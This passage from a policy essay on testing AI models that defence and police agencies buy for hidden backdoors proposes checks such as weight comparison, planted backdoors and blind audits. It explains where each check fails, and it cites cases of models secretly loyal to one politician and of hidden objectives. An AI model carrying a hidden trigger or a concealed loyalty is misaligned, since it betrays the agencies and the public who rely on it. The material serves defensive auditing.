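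On 25 September, a US appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law.

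Under the majority's reasoning, a buyer can treat a supplier as a risk without first finding a backdoor. That makes sense because detection methods are poor. But almost any company that trains and updates its own model has similar influence over it, so a buyer can't use this argument to tell a trustworthy supplier from a dangerous one.

Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, connects the dispute with the White House memorandum published in June. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A hidden trigger that makes an agent stop working would give whoever controls it this power. A contract might deter a supplier with a reputation and assets to lose, but it would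 not bind a foreign intelligence service that had poisoned the supplier's data. To address that threat, the "other means" would have to include a way to find the trigger.

### Access to the model

Most methods for looking inside a model need more access than a normal customer gets. The table compares the access they need with what the two most common ways of obtaining a language model provide.

| Method | What the buyer needs | Closed model behind an interface | Downloadable open model |
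|---|---|---|---|
| Reading answers, sampling the user's side | Prompts and answers | Yes, though the supplier may restrict some techniques | Yes |
| Probes and SAEs | Activations | Not normally | Yes |
| Comparison with a base model | Both sets of weights | No | Yes, if the base model is public |
| Memorisation scanner | Attention patterns and next-token probabilities | Not normally | Yes |
| Search of the training data | The data | No | Rarely |

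A defence ministry may therefore have the best access to the models it has most reason to distrust. DeepSeek-V3, the large model in the Jane Street contest, comes from a Chinese company, and anyone can download its weights. The White House memorandum directs agencies to adopt the most advanced commercial models without delay, but many companies do not release the weights of those models.

A supplier that won't release weights could offer to run the probes itself, or to return activations along with the model's answers, as the service in the Jane Street contest did. This is useful if the buyer is worried that an outsider tampered with the model, but nearly worthless if the buyer distrusts the supplier, who could return activations from a clean model and then put a different one into service. The buyer would at least need to run the model on hardware it controls, perhaps at the supplier's premises,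 and confirm that the same file goes into service.

Police forces are less able than defence ministries to use these methods. A ministry has its own test organisations, staff with security clearances, and contracts large enough that it can bargain for access to weights. A police force may buy a finished product from a company that rents the underlying model from another company. That seller has no weights to hand over and may not know when the model changes. England and Wales have 43 territorial forces, and few of them could employ people able to fit a probe or train an SAE. It would make more sense for one national body to test each version of a model and tell every force the result.

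Police have one advantage over the military, because much of their work with language models, such as summarising statements or searching records, leaves a trail that they can check later. If a force discovered after two years that a backdoor had made an agent leave one person's name out of its search results, it could repeat the old searches with a different model and find what was missing. The military may not get a chance to repeat a task if an agent fails during an attack.

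### A test that the evidence could justify

The research supports a test with six parts: recorded provenance, comparison with a declared base model, secretly planted backdoors, blind auditors, thresholds fixed in advance, and retesting after updates. TrojAI's researchers also recommended combining safeguards. The experiments examined these parts separately and under easier conditions, so any estimate of how well they would work together is a guess.

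#### Records and comparison

The supplier should first hand over a record of everyone who trained, fine-tuned, merged or compressed the model, with a cryptographic hash of the file at each step. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The Pentagon's guidebook already recommends "data cards", which record where training data came from, when and why someone collected it, and how the developers transformed it.

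Hashes would expose a file that somebody swapped or altered between two recorded steps. The wider record might also reveal an unexplained round of fine-tuning or a dataset from an unknown contractor. But a hash shows only that a file has not changed, so it would miss any backdoor already in the model when the developer calculated the first hash. That includes backdoors from poisoned web pages that the developer collected in good faith. A dishonest developer could also invent the record.

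The buyer should then subtract the declared base model's weights from the delivered model's and check that both have the documented architecture. The buyer must get the base model from its original publisher, because a seller who supplied both models could put the same backdoor in each, and the subtraction would cancel it out.

This comparison should expose edits to a few neurons. It would miss a backdoor in the base model, and it could easily miss one that the supplier trained in alongside thousands of legitimate examples. A buyer who has the fine-tuning data could repeat the training and compare the results. But a mismatch wouldn't prove tampering, because training repeatedly on the same inputs can produce different models, according to the Pentagon's manual.

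Neither of these checks covers the harness around the model. Ordinary cyber testing is the natural place for that. The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) sets the Pentagon's current procedures for cyber testing during development. (The Department of War is the Pentagon's newer name for itself.)

#### Measuring the testers

An agency also needs to know how good its testers are. A separate team could plant backdoors in some models, fine-tune others harmlessly, and mix both kinds into the testers' normal work. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, similarly recommends that testers stage a simulated backdoor attack to check that a monitor detects it.

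Planted backdoors would expose a test that doesn't work, or testers who have become careless after passing many clean models in a row. They would also let the agency measure its own detection and false-positive rates instead of relying on another laboratory's figures.

The estimates would be rough, however. If the testers caught 18 of 20 tampered models and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean ones, the agency could be 95% confident only that the true detection rate was above about 72%. By the same calculation, the false-positive rate could be as high as about 22%. Forty audits are too many for each purchase, so it would be better to spread them over a year and pool the results.

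This test would mainly miss backdoors that the planting team didn't think of, so outside attackers should plant some of the backdoors. The agency would also have to track every tampered copy and destroy it afterwards, because accidentally putting one into service would be worse than not testing at all.

The people who examine the models should be blind. In particular, they should not know which model was delivered or what the supplier has claimed about it. The exercise works only if the delivered model doesn't stand out, so the planting team should fine-tune its own models for similar work.

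At least two teams should audit the model separately, one with access to the weights and the other with only prompts and answers. The first could find suspicious representations, and the second could find strange behaviour that the first overlooks because it is focused on its tools. In Anthropic's four-team audit, two teams with the same access took very different amounts of time to find the hidden objective, so one team's failure is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Blind auditors are good at noticing things that nobody put on a checklist, but they would miss a narrow trigger that never came up in their prompts, unless it left a detectable trace in the weights or in the activations on other text.

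The Pentagon's manual already has a form of blinding, but in the opposite direction, because developers never see the independent test data. That data must include unfamiliar situations and allow for erroneous inputs. Withholding it stops a developer from training a model to pass that particular test. But a saboteur doesn't need to see the data, because a model with a rare trigger will pass almost any set of prompts its maker has never seen.

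#### Deciding what counts as a failure

Before anyone examines the delivered model, the agency should write down its thresholds and what will happen if each one is crossed. Otherwise, testers facing a deadline can find an innocent explanation for an alarm. Testers can also adjust their estimates to clear a fixed threshold, as the blue team in the UK sandbagging game may have done. Applying the thresholds to scores that nobody can adjust by hand would be safer.

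The people who will use the agent should also choose the balance between missed backdoors and false alarms. The Pentagon's guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose developer is rewarded under the contract only for catching attacks. That detector may raise so many false alarms that it becomes useless on a real mission. A contractor paid for each backdoor it finds would have a similar incentive.

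Fixed thresholds prevent a buyer from explaining away a bad result, but they do not improve the detector, so a backdoor that produces low scores will still pass. An agency should not automatically reject a flagged model, because current methods also flag many clean ones. It could instead send the model to a second team that uses different methods.

#### Testing again after updates

The Pentagon's manual requires programmes to decide in advance which changes to a system in service will trigger new tests. Testers must also support a return to an earlier version or a safer mode if something goes wrong.

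Time is the obstacle to relying on these methods. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing can take longer than a supplier needs to produce the next version, and that even small changes to the training can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand. If a full audit takes two months and the supplier releases a new version every month, the agency will always be running a model that is either out of date or not fully tested.

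As a compromise, the agency could check the hash and subtract the previous version's weights after every update, but repeat the planted-backdoor and blind-audit stages only when the base model changes or the subtraction shows something unexpected. This would catch a crude edit slipped into a routine update, but it would miss a backdoor that passed the first audit, because both versions would contain it. It could also miss a backdoor that a saboteur built up in steps too small to attract attention, so the agency should sometimes also compare the current version with the oldest one it accepted.

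Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. The advisers would give input only when the company wanted it. This arrangement could speed up ordinary reviews, and an adviser who sees the training process might notice irregularities that are not visible in the finished model. But it is a poor substitute for blind auditing, because advisers who have worked with a company for a year know what it intended to build and would rather not suspect their colleagues there.

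A model that passed all six parts could still contain a backdoor. The acceptance document should therefore list the tools and permissions the agent may have, and state that an increase in its authority is a reason to test again. A pass might be enough for an agent that drafts reports for a person to read, but it would be weak support for giving the same model unsupervised control of a weapon or of the only copy of a police force's evidence.

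### When the buyer is the one hiding something

The test above protects an agency from its suppliers but doesn't protect the public from the agency, which may have its own reasons to hide an instruction in a model. A police agent could leave out complaints against certain officers. A military agent could obey one faction during a political crisis and ignore lawful orders from everyone else. Lamerton and Roger's models, which were secretly loyal to one politician, show that the military example is technically plausible, although those models only gave advice in conversation.

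A buyer could plant a hidden objective more easily than an outside saboteur could. The White House memorandum allows agencies to customise commercial models or build their own, and it requires their AI to have "steerability", defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. Any legitimate user needs that ability, but someone planting a hidden objective would use it too. The buyer might not have to change the weights, since it writes the agent's standing instructions and controls the harness.

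The memorandum prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for enforcing this, but they are also the people most able to order a hidden instruction. It creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court. The civil-liberties group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports constitutional rights in words only.

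Suppliers are one possible check, because they know what their models were like before delivery and can refuse to help. That check is getting weaker in the United States. A national security memorandum orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A good argument for this order is that an elected government shouldn't depend on a company's permission to defend the country. But if suppliers can neither restrict a model's use nor inspect it after delivery, someone else must be able to do both.

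Legislatures are the obvious candidates to provide outside scrutiny of defence agencies, because they can demand documents and question officials. The US defence act for 2026 has a section on notifying Congress of waivers under the weapons directive (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*), but a waiver notice does not give Congress access to a model's weights. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Its operational test office evaluates weapons independently of the programmes that buy them, but the office reports to the defence secretary as well as to Congress, so it would be badly placed to investigate an instruction from senior leadership.

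Outside inspection of the police is easier to arrange. The EU AI Act has data-protection authorities or similar bodies supervise high-risk law-enforcement systems. They can obtain a system's documentation and training data, and in some circumstances its source code. Data-protection authorities were set up to protect personal data, and they would need new staff or outside laboratories to examine a model's activations. In Britain, Parliament could give the same job to the police inspectorate or the Information Commissioner, but either would also need specialists.

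An inspector checking an agency that has bought a model would need different powers from the agency's own testers. The inspector should copy the model, its standing instructions and its harness from the running system without notice, because an agency that knows the date can present a clean version. The original supplier could give the base model directly to the inspector, who could then see what the agency had changed. The inspector's staff would need security clearances, and their appointments should not depend on the agency they inspect.

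Secrecy also makes inspection harder, because defence and police agencies have lawful reasons to give an agent instructions that outsiders can't see, such as protecting an informant's identity. An inspector who found a concealed conditional behaviour would not know whether it came from one of these instructions. The law could require the agency to deposit a sealed list of all such instructions before the inspection, and a judge or a legislative committee could open it afterwards. Any concealed behaviour missing from the list would then need an explanation.

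This arrangement could catch an agency that had hidden an instruction from its overseers. It would fail if the overseers had approved the instruction, or if the agency changed the model after the inspectors left. More frequent inspections would help with later changes. If the overseers had approved the instruction, the inspectors would need to be able to tell the public that something was wrong, even if they couldn't reveal what it was.
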